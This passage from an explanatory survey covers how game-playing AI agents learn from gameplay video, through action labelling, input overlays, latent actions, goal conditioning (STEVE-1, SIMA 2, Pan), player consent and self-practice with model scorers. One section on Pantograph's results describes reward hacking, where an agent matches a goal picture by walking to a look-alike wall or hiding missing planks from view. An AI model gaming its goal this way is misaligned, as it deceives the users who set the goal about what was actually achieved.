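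These percentages are lower than the 90.6 percent of VPT's model, but the measure is stricter. It counts only moments when the player or the model pressed or released a key, and the two must agree on the same twentieth of a second. If the model predicts a press one step late, that counts as two errors, a missing press and a false one.

#### Two unseen games

The case for a generalist depends on how well it works on games it has never trained on. Choi and colleagues recorded 2.3 hours each of *Battlefield 6*, a shooter, and *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, a 2D adventure that uses only the keyboard. They tested the generalist unchanged, then with a short stretch of the player's real inputs at the start, and then after fine-tuning on the new game. The mouse column gives the average factor by which the predicted movements were too large or too small, so 1 is perfect.

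| Model | Battlefield 6, keyboard | Battlefield 6, horizontal mouse scale | Ogu, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for this game | 62% | 1.00 | 12% |
| Generalist, zero-shot | 48% | 3.13 | 28% |
| Generalist, short example | 53% | 1.07 | 28% |
| Generalist, fine-tuned | 59% | 1.06 | 27% |

The paper's text reports 63 percent keyboard accuracy for the generalist on Battlefield 6, level with the specialist, but its results table doesn't support that. The generalist's only figures near 63 are its correlations for vertical mouse movement, so the number may come from the wrong column. On Ogu, the generalist more than doubled the specialist's score but was still wrong nearly three times out of four, and fine-tuning didn't help.

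The evidence for labelling games the model has never trained on is weak. Choi and colleagues used the model to label 1,055 hours of YouTube video, all from the 20 games in its training set. Even so, training it took 192 hours of graphics-processor time and cost about $800, while paying people $20 an hour to record as much play would have cost around $21,000.

#### What a wrong mouse scale does to a policy

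The factor of 3.13 comes from *mouse sensitivity*, a setting in most 3D games that controls how far the view turns for a given mouse movement. Suppose two players each turn 90 degrees at the same corner. Anna moves the mouse 300 units at high sensitivity, while Ben moves it 900 at low sensitivity. Their videos are identical, but the mouse movements recorded as labels differ by a factor of three.

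A policy trained on both players with a squared-error loss learns to move the mouse 600 units. That turns the view 180 degrees on Anna's computer, back the way it came, and 60 degrees on Ben's, into the wall. A policy that outputs probabilities does a little better, learning to move 300 units half the time and 900 the other half. On Anna's computer, it turns correctly at half the corners and 270 degrees at the others. More video from Anna and Ben won't help, because the image of the corner doesn't show the mouse sensitivity.

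A model can infer the player's setting from how far the view turned after an earlier movement, and the generalist corrected its scale this way. When it was given about a third of a second of the player's real inputs, its scale error in Battlefield 6 fell from 3.13 to 1.07. It presumably keeps to the scale it started with, because it receives its own earlier predictions as input. Without the real inputs, its label for a 90-degree turn would produce a turn of either 29 or 282 degrees at the player's setting. The published ratio doesn't show which, because the team inverted every value below 1.

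Web videos don't include the players' real inputs, so this correction isn't available where it is most needed. How much that matters depends on whether the error is consistent. If the labeller is off by the same factor in every video of a game, testers can compensate by changing the sensitivity setting. If the factor varies from video to video, the policy has Anna's and Ben's problem.

### Reading the controller off the screen

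Some players who post gameplay videos online show a small picture of a gamepad in a corner, with buttons that light up when pressed. The practice began among speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, and has spread to many players of action games. Researchers can use these *input overlays* as a record of the player's actions if they can turn the picture back into data. Magne and colleagues collected 38,739 such videos by 818 people for NitroGen, totaling 71,000 hours.

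They extracted the actions in three stages:

1. **Finding the gamepad.** A program compared 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers. If at least 20 points lined up with one of them, it cut out that part of the screen.
2. **Reading the buttons and sticks.** A network received two consecutive cut-outs and output whether each button was down and where each joystick stood on an 11-by-11 grid. To train it, the team drew controllers in random states onto game frames, using the same overlay programs that players use, and varied their size, transparency and video compression. This gave them 8 million frames whose correct labels they already knew.
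3. **Discarding idle play.** The team kept only stretches in which the player was doing something in at least half of the time steps. That left 55 percent of the video, or about 40,000 hours.

The team added the third stage because a model trained on all the video predicted the *null action*, doing nothing, too often. VPT's training skipped only the idle steps, while NitroGen drops whole stretches of play around them. NitroGen's filtering probably removes much sensible waiting, such as standing behind cover until a guard has passed, so a policy trained on the rest has fewer chances to learn it.

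To measure accuracy, the team recorded play in six games with known inputs and added overlays of varying type, size and transparency. The network got the buttons right in 96 percent of frames, and its joystick positions accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the true ones ($R^2$ = 0.84). The button figure may overstate the network's accuracy, because most buttons are up in most frames. Choi and colleagues' model scored the same 96 percent on mouse buttons even with no offset, when its other predictions were close to useless. The joystick figure is more informative, and it is lower than the 0.97 that VPT's model reached for the mouse without an on-screen display of the inputs. The network has to locate a tiny stick in a compressed and often see-through overlay.

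#### Why the policy must not see the overlay

Magne and colleagues cover the on-screen controller in every training frame because it shows the action that the policy is supposed to predict. If it were visible, reading it would be the easiest way to lower the loss, and the policy could predict the player's inputs almost perfectly without learning anything about enemies or ledges. There is no overlay to read when the policy plays, because nobody is holding a controller.

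#### What a late label teaches

Overlay programs show each press slightly late. At 20 steps a second, a delay of a tenth of a second would mean that when a player running towards a gap presses jump at the very edge, the overlay shows the press two steps later.

| Step | Picture | Player's input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at the edge | run and jump | run |
| 101 | leaving the ground | run and jump | run |
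| 102 | in the air | run and jump | run and jump |

A policy trained on these labels learns to keep running at the edge and to press jump once it is in the air. When it plays, it runs straight into the gap, because the frames in which it has learned to press jump appear only after a jump has happened. The policy has learned to predict an action from the action's result, as an inverse dynamics model does.

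NitroGen should be less affected by this because it predicts 16 actions at a time from one frame. From a frame just before the edge, it would learn a sequence that contains the jump, but two steps late. That delay makes no difference when walking across a field, but it can be fatal in a game that requires precise jumps.

If only one video in five has the delay, the policy learns to jump at the edge with probability 0.8. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, it crosses ten gaps in a row about one time in nine ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), but if it always takes the most likely action, it crosses them all. A minority of wrong labels can therefore be harmless, whereas a delay that most videos share remains in the policy however much video is added. Shifting the labels back by the length of the delay would fix this, much as Choi and colleagues slide their frames, but Magne and colleagues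 describe no such correction.

The videos contain other sources of noise too. Some players remap their buttons, so the same press means different things in different videos, and chat windows or subscription prompts cover parts of the picture. The trained model still played a wide range of games, so the labels were good enough to learn from.

#### More than 1,000 games, unevenly

Overlays yield far more video than the Generalist-IDM has labelled so far, and nobody has to play just to collect data. But the hours are spread unevenly across games. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours each and together make up over a third of the dataset, while more than 150 games have an hour or less. Action role-playing games account for 35 percent of the hours. Strategy games and other keyboard games are scarce, because the method works only when players use a gamepad and choose to show it on screen.

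### Logging the inputs during play

If the recording software stores the player's inputs along with the video, researchers don't have to infer the actions. Claru's *Game Data Collector* (2026), a job advertisement, apparently offers $15 to $25 an hour to people who play while a program logs every keystroke, mouse movement and click. It invites casual as well as competitive players, because some training methods need varied play more than expert play. At those wages, recording as many hours of play as NitroGen's dataset contains would cost between $600,000 and $1 million.

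General Intuition, an AI company, has access to a much larger supply without that cost. It trains models on clips from Medal, an app for recording and sharing short gameplay clips that is owned by the same parent company. Medal has reported more than 15 million monthly users, who made more than 2.5 billion clips in a year. By September 2026, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026), it had more than 17 million users and was on track for 3 billion clips a year. General Intuition is seeking customers in robotics and autonomous driving.

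Clips are a poor unit for comparing datasets. If the average clip lasted 15 seconds, the length of one example on Medal's site, 3 billion clips would hold 12.5 million hours, about 300 times as much as NitroGen's dataset. Training a policy depends on how many of the clips come with actions, and the company has given no exact count. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Pim de Witte, described its models as trained on billions of action-labelled videos.

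#### Verbs instead of keys

Medal stores players' actions as verbs such as "jump" or "rudder-left", not as key presses. According to a Medal post on privacy, the app identifies inputs that belong to the game, translates them into these verbs on the player's computer, and discards the originals. It ignores typed text and long runs of numbers, and stops recording when the player switches to another window.

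The company presents this as a way to protect its users, but it also changes what a model can learn. A verb such as "jump" means the same thing in every game, but an agent that has learned it still needs to know which key makes a character jump in each game. Verbs also capture little of the mouse's exact path, and controlling that path is most of the skill in a shooter.

Some of the clips contain a second record of the inputs, because Medal draws its keyboard or controller display into the video when a player switches it on. A network like NitroGen's could recover the inputs from such a clip, and Medal lists controller overlays among the data its models use. Anyone who trains a policy on these clips has to cover the display first.

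#### Highlights

People save a clip when something exciting has happened, so the data should contain many clutch shots and last-second goals and few long walks, wrong turns or dull defeats. In GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, an interview from June 2026, de Witte called this criticism shallow, saying that the company has access to many kinds of data and that it is better to start from a very large dataset than a small one. That may be right for quick reactions, but highlights are less useful for learning anything that takes twenty minutes, because almost no clip shows a task from beginning to end.

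General Intuition has also started paying people to play games. Its platform Nerve assigns them specific games and records the screen along with which keys they press, when, and for how long, according to a draft of its *Nerve Privacy Policy* (2026). Medal discards this raw key input.

### Learning a code in place of the actions

All these methods try to recover the player's inputs. Researchers can also train on video without knowing those inputs, by having a network learn a *latent action*, a code for what changed between two frames that is not tied to any real key or motor. Jake Bruce, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Genie* (2024), and Seonghyeon Ye, Joel Jang and colleagues did it for robots in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (LAPA, 2024).

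The method trains two networks together. An encoder $E$ receives a frame and a later one, and has to pick one code $z_t$ from a short list. A decoder $D$ receives the first frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame:

$$z_t = E(o_t, o_{t+k}), \qquad \min_{E,D} \sum_t \lVert D(o_t, z_t) - o_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

Genie's list had eight codes, so each code carries only three bits of information. That is far too little to describe a picture, but the decoder already has the first picture and lacks only what changed. The codes are therefore most useful when they stand for the most common changes. In a platform game, where characters run and jump across a 2D level, these include moving left, moving right and jumping. The network learns these codes without any action labels.

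Once the encoder works, it can label any video with codes. A policy then learns by behavioural cloning to predict the next code from the current frame alone. This policy cannot play a game yet, because games do not accept the codes as input.

Researchers need a small amount of play recorded with real inputs to connect the codes to the game's controls. Bruce and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, a simple platform game. They labelled expert play with codes, trained a policy to predict the codes, and then used a few recordings with real inputs to match each code to an input. If code five mostly occurs when the player holds the right button, the agent presses right whenever its policy predicts five. With 200 samples with real inputs, the agent scored as well as one trained on real actions throughout.

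LAPA gets to real controls differently. Its policy also takes an instruction in words. After pretraining, the team replaces the output layer that produced codes with a new one that produces robot movements, then fine-tunes the whole model on a small set of robot recordings. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a network that already relates pictures and instructions to changes in the scene.

This method can use a large amount of video because it needs no action labels. Genie's training set contained 30,000 hours of platform games, selected for quality from about 244,000 hours. However, a code records what changed on the screen but not who changed it. In a shooter, an enemy who runs across the view changes many pixels without any input from the player, while reloading a gun changes only a few. A longer list of codes can represent small actions like reloading, but it can also represent more of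 the enemy's movement. Ye and colleagues found that LAPA did worse than pretraining on real actions when a task needed fine movements such as grasping.

CoinRun was an easy test because it takes only a few buttons to play. Minecraft has far more controls, so 200 samples would probably not be enough there.

 Ryu and colleagues' Minecraft agent avoids the need for recorded samples altogether, at the price of practising in the game.

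### What the players agreed to

All of this data shows somebody playing, and those people have agreed to very different things.

| Data | What the player agreed to | Can the player withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings by Choi and colleagues | Screen capture and input logging, with informed consent | Yes |
| YouTube videos labelled by the Generalist-IDM | Nothing specific; the team chose uploads with permissive licences | No procedure described |
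| NitroGen's overlay videos | Nothing specific; the videos are public | No procedure described |
| Medal clips | Use of clips for AI research while a setting is on | Yes, at any time |
| Nerve recordings | Use of video and raw inputs for AI training, in return for pay | No; the company keeps them indefinitely |

Medal tells its users that they own their data and that opting out removes all their past data, but it does not say what happens to models already trained on that data. Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training* explains how to turn the setting off. Its wording suggests that the setting is on by default, but it does not state this.

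General Intuition's draft terms for Nerve are stricter. Only adults may take part. Closing an account does not delete the recordings, which can include voice chat, and the company may pass them to partners and customers. Nerve pays its players, but they can't leave with their data as Medal's unpaid users can.

A permissive licence on a YouTube video doesn't mean that YouTube or the game's owner has agreed to its use. Choi and colleagues write that they had to renew cookies often and limit their download speed to get past YouTube's bot detection, so YouTube evidently had not agreed to the downloads. Neither they nor Magne and colleagues mention permission from the companies that own the games.

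Platforms that host gameplay video have begun to claim it for their own use. In August 2026 the streaming site Twitch announced that it would train the AI models of its owner, Amazon, on streamers' content unless the streamers opted out, as 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* reports. eWeek's *Twitch AI Training Is On by Default* quotes Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, on the reason for this default: "If it's opt-in, nobody would opt-in." Amazon's models generate content and do not play games, but the same reason would apply to any collection of this size.

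## How can an agent that copies players be told what to do?

A policy trained by behavioural cloning does what players tend to do. OpenAI's Video PreTraining policy could chop wood, swim and hunt, but nobody could tell it which of these to do next, because its training data recorded players' actions but not their goals.

Suppose 100 recorded players start at the edge of a forest with nothing in their hands. Seventy chop a tree, 20 go exploring and 10 dig for dirt. The early frames look the same in all 100 recordings, so the policy can do no better than match the mixture:

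$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_g P(g \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o, g)$$

Here $o$ is what the player has seen so far, $P(g \mid o)$ is the share of players who have goal $g$ at that point, and $\pi(a \mid o, g)$ is how a player with that goal acts. The policy in effect draws a goal at random from $P(g \mid o)$, so it chops a tree in about 70 rollouts out of 100, and a user who wants dirt gets it one time in ten. Once the policy has started on a trunk, the frames it has seen show chopping, so it will probably carry on.

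*Goal conditioning* adds the goal $g$ to the policy's input, so that the user can choose it. The network needs only a small change, but preparing the training data is harder, because every stretch of play needs a goal and players don't record their intentions. Researchers have taken the goals from players' commentary, from people paid to give instructions, and from what happened later in the video.

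### What players say while they play

Many players talk while they record, sometimes saying what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues had closed captions for about 17,000 hours of their Minecraft video. They split this video into 30-second chunks and paired each frame with the words spoken during its chunk, plus the caption lines just before and after. An existing OpenAI model turned the words into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small new network fed these into the policy along with each frame. The team then fine-tuned one of its smaller policies on the captioned video.

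The policy was tested with sentences such as "I'm going to chop wood", with 1,000 five-minute episodes for each. It collected the most wood when the sentence was about wood, and the same held for seeds and dirt. It travelled further when the sentence was about exploring or finding water.

The steering failed on less common activities. The policy did not gather flowers or hunt when told to, and it made no visible extra progress towards a house when given the sentence "I'm going to make a house". In another test, the team opened the crafting menu, supplied materials and named an item. When they supplied enough for a stone pickaxe but named a wooden one, the policy often made the stone pickaxe. Baker and colleagues judged the steering too weak to be useful.

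Part of the trouble is probably that commentary is a poor record of what players intend. A player may chop a tree while thanking subscribers, or talk about a fight that ended ten seconds ago. But even an accurate caption adds little when the next action is already predictable from the frames. Suppose 95 out of 100 players with stone and sticks in the crafting menu make a stone pickaxe. A policy that ignores the captions and gives that choice a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20 on this decision. Using the captions could therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.20, on a choice that comes up once in several minutes of play, so training does little to connect the words with the choice. Users, however, most need to give instructions when they want something other than the usual next step.

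### Using what happened as the goal

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) started from the same OpenAI policy but did not rely on what players said. It used *hindsight relabelling*, which treats whatever happened later in a recording as the goal of the actions that came before. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues had introduced this method for reinforcement learning in 2017.

A ten-second recording at 20 steps a second, for example, has 200 steps. The program picks two steps at random, such as 140 and 200, and uses the 16 frames ending at each as goals.

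| Steps | What the player does | Goal attached in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | Walks through the forest to a tree | Frames 125–140, a log breaking off |
| 81–140 | Holds attack until the log breaks off | Frames 125–140, a log breaking off |
| 141–200 | Turns and runs after a pig | Frames 185–200, the pig close up |

Even if the player wanted the pig, these 140 steps ended with a log, so they are a valid example of how to get one. Nobody has to watch or label the recording, and other random picks would turn the same ten seconds into new examples. Lifshitz and colleagues put several goals into each training sequence, so the policy also trained on switching from one goal to the next.

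The policy does not receive the 16 frames themselves. It receives a summary from MineCLIP, a network that other researchers had trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP turns a clip into a list of numbers, $z$, and turns a matching piece of text into a similar list. The training loss is the usual one with the goal added:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\; z_1,\dots,z_t)$$

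The training data totaled about 750 hours. Roughly 540 were OpenAI's contractor recordings, and the other 210 came from OpenAI's own policies playing the game. To make that play more varied, the team switched between policies mid-run, wiped their memory and turned them to face new directions. The computing cost was $60.

To follow written instructions, the agent needs a second network that turns a sentence into the kind of list MineCLIP produces for a clip. Human labelling supplied only 2,000 instructions, each paired with a clip of less than a second, for a total of under half an hour of play. The team added similar clips that MineCLIP found in the rest of the data, and 8,000 instructions written by the language model GPT-3.5.

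#### Making the policy pay attention

The new policy still often ignored its goal and did what players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed a remedy from image generators called *classifier-free guidance*. During training, they removed the goal from one example in ten, so the same network also learned to act without one. During play, the network computes its scores for each action twice, with the goal ($f_{\text{goal}}$) and without it ($f_{\text{none}}$), and combines them:

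$$f = (1+\lambda)\,f_{\text{goal}} - \lambda\,f_{\text{none}}$$

Suppose the agent faces a tree, its goal is dirt, and it can only chop or dig. Without the goal as input, the policy gives chopping a score of 3 and digging a score of 0, so the probability of digging is 5 percent. With the goal, the scores are 2 and 1, and the probability rises to 27 percent, so the agent still usually chops. Combining the two sets of scores with $\lambda = 1$ gives 1 for chopping and 2 for digging, which raises the probability of digging to 73 percent. With $\lambda = 2$, the combined scores are 0 and 3, and the probability is 95 percent.

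Guidance only magnifies a difference the policy has already learned. If the two sets of scores are equal, as they nearly were for OpenAI's captioned policy at the crafting menu, the formula returns those same scores for any $\lambda$.

The finished agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks and did far better than OpenAI's captioned policy. Most of these tasks were short, such as chopping down a tree or digging a hole. For longer tasks, such as building something, a person had to give the agent a series of prompts, which greatly improved the results.

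### Instructions that come before the action

Google DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) project collected instructions from people. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained one agent to follow written English in more than ten 3D environments. Some were built for research, and others were commercial games, such as No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, used with their developers' agreement.

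The agent receives the screen image and an instruction, and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It has no access to the game's internal state, and the game does not pause while the agent computes its next move. Each copy of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor, so the team could not run the hundreds or thousands of simultaneous copies that reinforcement learning often requires.

The first SIMA followed short, direct instructions such as "Go to the campfire". It learned its language from the annotations on the recordings, so it could handle only words that appeared in them. It could not reply in words.

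#### The Setter and the Solver

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team described a successor in *SIMA 2* (2025). Its training data is mostly human play, which the team paired with language in different ways. In the simplest method, one person plays freely, then watches the recording and describes what they were doing at each point. In the "Setter-Solver" method, one person, the Setter, watches the game live and gives instructions, which another person, the Solver, carries out.

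It matters whether the instruction comes before or after the play. Suppose a player wanders over a hill, notices a campfire and walks up to it, and later labels the whole stretch "go to the campfire". A policy trained on this recording learns the walk over the hill as part of reaching a campfire, even though the player wasn't looking for one. If a Setter instead says "go to the campfire" at the bottom of the hill, the Solver has to find it, so they turn the camera, check for smoke and climb to get a better view. The recording then shows how a person searches for something they have been asked to find, which an agent given the same instruction needs to learn.

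Hindsight relabelling has the same flaw as later annotation, because it can treat the aimless walk as an attempt to reach the campfire in a later frame, but it needs no extra human work. A Setter-Solver session needs two people to make one recording, and the Solver does only what the Setter thinks to ask for. People playing on their own produce more varied and natural play. The SIMA Team used both methods and also had players attempt fixed tasks, such as "Craft a stone axe", from saved positions. It then cut most of the recordings into pieces with a single instruction each.

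### Building the agent on a language model

SIMA 2 is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes images and text as input and outputs actions. It is a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster general-purpose models. The agent writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and a program converts the text into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keys. At each step, the agent can also write a reply to the user or some reasoning for its own use.

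Without this training, Gemini failed at most tasks. Even with careful prompting, the unmodified Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 percent of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0 percent. Learning from enormous amounts of text and images evidently doesn't teach a model to use a mouse and keyboard in a 3D world.

#### Bridge data

Fine-tuning on human play alone would teach the model to act but not to talk or reason while acting, because players don't write down their thoughts as they play. The SIMA Team therefore chose a fairly small number of good recordings, each showing one instruction carried out successfully, and had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that had to fit what the player could see at that moment and did next. The team calls the result *bridge data*.

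The bridge data also includes stretches in which the player stays idle after finishing the task, so that the agent learns to stop. OpenAI and NVIDIA had removed idle play from their data to keep their agents from doing nothing. An agent that follows instructions needs some idle play in its data, because the next instruction may depend on the result of the last one staying unchanged.

Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning in this data by guessing why a player acted, already knowing the outcome. A wrong guess would teach the agent to give a plausible explanation for an action that had some other cause. The reasoning is still useful if it gets the agent to connect a vague request to a specific act, and some of the results suggest that it does. Asked to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and walked there. It followed instructions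 in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data was all in English, and it took an axe emoji and a tree emoji to mean chopping down a tree. When a user asked what some egg-shaped objects in No Man's Sky were made of, it went over to them, read the text on the screen and answered that they contained carbon.

The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning in the same environments, on tasks where a program could check for success. The finished agent succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA in the games both had trained on, and it did better in games new to both.

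#### What Gemini lost

Fine-tuning on key presses can damage a language model's existing abilities, much as reinforcement learning erased unused skills in OpenAI's Minecraft agent. The SIMA Team tried to prevent this by mixing gameplay with ordinary Gemini training data. It then compared the agent with the original Flash-Lite on tests of coding (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The figures give the change as a share of the original model's score.

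| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had solved 60 percent of the AIME problems, the agent would have solved about 45 percent after supervised training and 51 percent after reinforcement learning. *SIMA 2* calls the losses minor and reports that reinforcement learning added no significant further loss. "Minor" is a generous description of losing a quarter or a sixth of a score, and these losses occurred even with the ordinary data mixed in. The second claim fits AIME, where the agent partly recovered, but the loss in coding doubled and the loss in science grew. Some of the change in AIME may be chance, because each exam has only 15 questions.

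Other researchers have found that training on action data alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation, whereas SIMA 2 kept most of its abilities. Its loss of mathematical ability will not affect a player who asks it to build a campfire, but would matter more if one model had to both plan a long project and carry it out. The team therefore had Gemini Pro direct SIMA 2. At intervals, Gemini Pro reviewed the recent video, wrote the next instruction for SIMA 2 and kept a written summary for its own use. Together, the two models built a campfire from a diagram that showed the steps.

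### Learning goals from half a million hours of video

Paying people for instructions limits the data to what they record for the purpose. Pantograph, a robotics company, avoids this by using hindsight relabelling during pretraining. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) introduces Pan, a model with 4 billion weights that takes a picture as its goal. According to Alex, a founder who answered questions on the forum Hacker News, Pantograph trained Pan on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, seven times what OpenAI used.

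Training STEVE-1 required recorded or inferred actions for every step of its data. Pan needs these actions only at the end, because most of its training uses functions that depend only on video frames.

One is a *value function*, which estimates how likely it is that a goal frame $g$ will appear later, given the frames so far:

$$V(o_1,\dots,o_t,\; g) \approx P(g \text{ appears after step } t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

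The ten-second forest recording shows how such a function learns. If the goal is frame 140, where the log breaks off, then frames 1 to 139 count as situations from which the player reached the goal. In frames 141 to 200 the player chases the pig and no other log breaks off, so those frames count as situations from which the player did not reach it. Over many recordings, the value for this goal becomes high for a player beside a tree and low for one in the middle of an ocean. This training does not require knowing which keys the player pressed.

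The other function predicts the next frame for a player who is pursuing the goal. For frame 80 and the log goal, it would predict the trunk in the middle of the screen with the first cracks in it. This function is like a policy, except that it outputs the result of an action instead of the action itself.

To control the game, the model still has to learn which inputs produce which frames, and Pantograph uses a much smaller dataset with actions for this. The value function makes this step easier because the agent only has to find the input that raises the value now, not plan the whole job. For example, if the value for the log goal is 0.40 three steps from the tree, 0.55 next to the trunk and 0.25 facing away, an agent three steps from the tree can raise the value by walking forward.

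A value function is normally defined for one policy, because the chance of reaching a goal depends on who is playing. With a creeper (a monster that explodes) three blocks away, an expert is much more likely than a beginner to reach the village. Web video shows players of every skill level, so Pan has to estimate each player's skill from the earlier frames.

A value learned this way cannot separate what a player caused from what would have happened anyway. A sunset follows almost every recorded afternoon, whatever the player does, so a frame of a sunset teaches the model nothing about acting. When someone on Hacker News asked whether the team had to pick good goal images by hand, Alex said it did not. Alex compared the method to predicting the next word of a text, where many predictions are dull but enough are hard that the model learns from them. That worked for language models, but whether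 it works as well for actions depends on how many frames in ordinary play are both hard to reach and dependent on what the player does.

#### What Pan can do

Pan's pretraining included no list of tasks. Its team made the test goals afterwards, as pictures the model had not seen before. They include reaching a village, leaving a snowy area, extending a cobblestone wall, building a small tower, laying a wooden floor in a house, and harvesting a crop and replanting it. In some tests, the agent appears to start with the wrong tool in its hand, such as an axe when the goal is to lay a floor. Pantograph reports that Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects, get through difficult jumping courses and build requested structures.

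Alex says the characters that game studios program by hand are much more consistent than Pan, but Pan can do a wider range of things. Alex expects Pan to beat general language models at tasks that need many decisions in real time. Alex also says that Hafner and colleagues' Minecraft agent, Dreamer, needs a reward function written for each task, while Pan needs only a picture. These claims come from a founder whose company is considering selling access to Pan, but the admission about consistency makes them easier to believe. Pan plays only Minecraft so far, and it does not understand language.

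Pantograph also includes *reward hacking* in its account of the results. An agent hacks its reward when it satisfies the measure it was trained on in a way its makers did not intend, as OpenAI's agent did with the glitch in the recipe menu. Goals given as pictures give an agent many ways to do this, because a picture specifies only what the screen should show, not the change the user wants in the world. If the picture shows a finished cobblestone wall, the agent could match it by walking to another wall that looks the same. If it shows a wooden floor, the agent could stand where the missing planks are out of view.

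### Words or pictures

| | Goal in words | Goal as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses well | Kinds of things ("a red house"), the order of steps, questions | Exact shapes and positions |
| Expresses badly | Where precisely each block should go | "Any tree will do", "don't hurt the villagers", anything off screen |
| Training data | Captions, paid instructions or text written by a model | Later frames of any video |
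| What the user must have | A sentence | An image of a result that may not exist yet |

A picture usually specifies too much. A screenshot of a finished tower also shows the weather, the time of day, the item in the player's hand and where the player stood, without indicating which of these the user cares about. STEVE-1's summaries of 16 frames are less specific than Pan's single frames, because MineCLIP was trained to match clips with words and so tends to keep what people talk about. These summaries suit a request for wood, but would work poorly for requesting a tower of a particular height.

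An instruction can also name a result that is thousands of steps away. The four agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* were told only to defeat the Ender Dragon. They did it in 27 hours, using 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. They are language models that can plan, so they worked out all the intermediate goals themselves. STEVE-1 accepts any sentence, but it cannot break an instruction like that one into steps.

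SIMA 2 can combine the two kinds of goal because Gemini already takes both text and images. A user can draw on the current frame to mark a place or a path and add a sentence about what to do there. In one test, the user sketched a tree and asked the agent to find that kind of object and interact with it appropriately. SIMA 2 found a tree and chopped it down. Pantograph instead plans to add language to a model trained on pictures, using data such as transcripts of game streams. The transcripts will contain the same loose talk that made OpenAI's captions a weak guide, but Pan's successors would be able to pursue goals before they learned any words for them.

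## Can these agents become better than the players they copied?

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to match human players, whether they play well or badly. Suppose a Minecraft task takes five decisions, and each player gets each one right nine times in ten. A player then completes the task without a mistake 59 percent of the time ($0.9^5$), and so does a policy that samples its actions in the same proportions.

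A policy that always takes the most common action can beat the average player, because it leaves out mistakes that only a minority of players make. It can leave out wrong labels too, if they are a minority. But it repeats any mistake that most players make, and it can't find a route that none of them took.

To do better than the players it copied, an agent needs a signal that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, and some good attempts to start from. Imitation provides those first good attempts. For example, an agent that has copied the habit of holding down the attack button can chop its first logs.

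OpenAI's Minecraft agent started with copied skills and learned to make iron pickaxes more often than the contractors did, but this took 230,000 hours of practice and a hand-written list of rewards. Researchers have since looked for more efficient ways to practice and for rewards that don't have to be written by hand for each game.

### Tasks that a program can check

After learning from human recordings, SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's instruction-following agent, practised on tasks in its training games. Each task had a saved game position, an instruction and a function that checked for success. The team created some tasks by placing contractors at random points in a game and asking them what a player could do from there. It created others by running the checking functions over the human recordings to find where players had achieved something, then pairing each achievement with a nearby position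 in the game. The team then dropped the tasks that people could not finish within a time limit.

Commercial games rarely give outside programs access to their internal state, so the team's automatic tests for these games rely on the screen and the agent's inputs. A test might, for example, detect the message that appears when a player picks up wood. In many tests the message must stay on screen for several seconds, so an agent that succeeds by accident and quickly moves on does not pass. Some tests also fail an agent that keeps acting after it has finished.

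In the games it had practised, the finished agent came close to experienced human players who had the same time limits. But some limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without time limits, especially in combat. *SIMA 2* compares the finished agent with the first SIMA, which was not built on Gemini, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from practice.

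### Practice without a human teacher

A checking function still takes a person to write it. The SIMA Team tried to remove that step in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had kept out of the agent's training. Two Gemini models took over the human jobs:

1. **Proposing tasks.** One model received the current state of the game and suggested something the agent could probably do from there.
2. **Scoring attempts.** Another model received the video of each attempt and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Its rubric covered whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The team had adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with people's judgements of which of two attempts was better.
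3. **Training.** The agent trained on its own scored attempts, then went back to the game to produce more.

To measure improvement, the team first ran the loop on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. The agent initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. Over successive rounds, its scores rose above 50 on every task, and its average passed that of people with several hours' experience of ASKA.

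The team then let the task-proposing model choose what the agent practised, with instructions to favour skills that help a player progress. The model could use the agent's scores to focus practice on its weaknesses. One weakness was using ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike the menus in the training games, and the agent eventually learned to use it. In the final test, a person told the agent step by step what to make next. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had without this practice.

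#### When the scorer is wrong

Wrong scores do the most harm while a skill is new. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that really succeed, $h$ the chance that the scorer passes a real success, and $f$ the chance that it passes a failure. The share of passed attempts that are really failures is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,f}{(1-s)\,f + s\,h}$$

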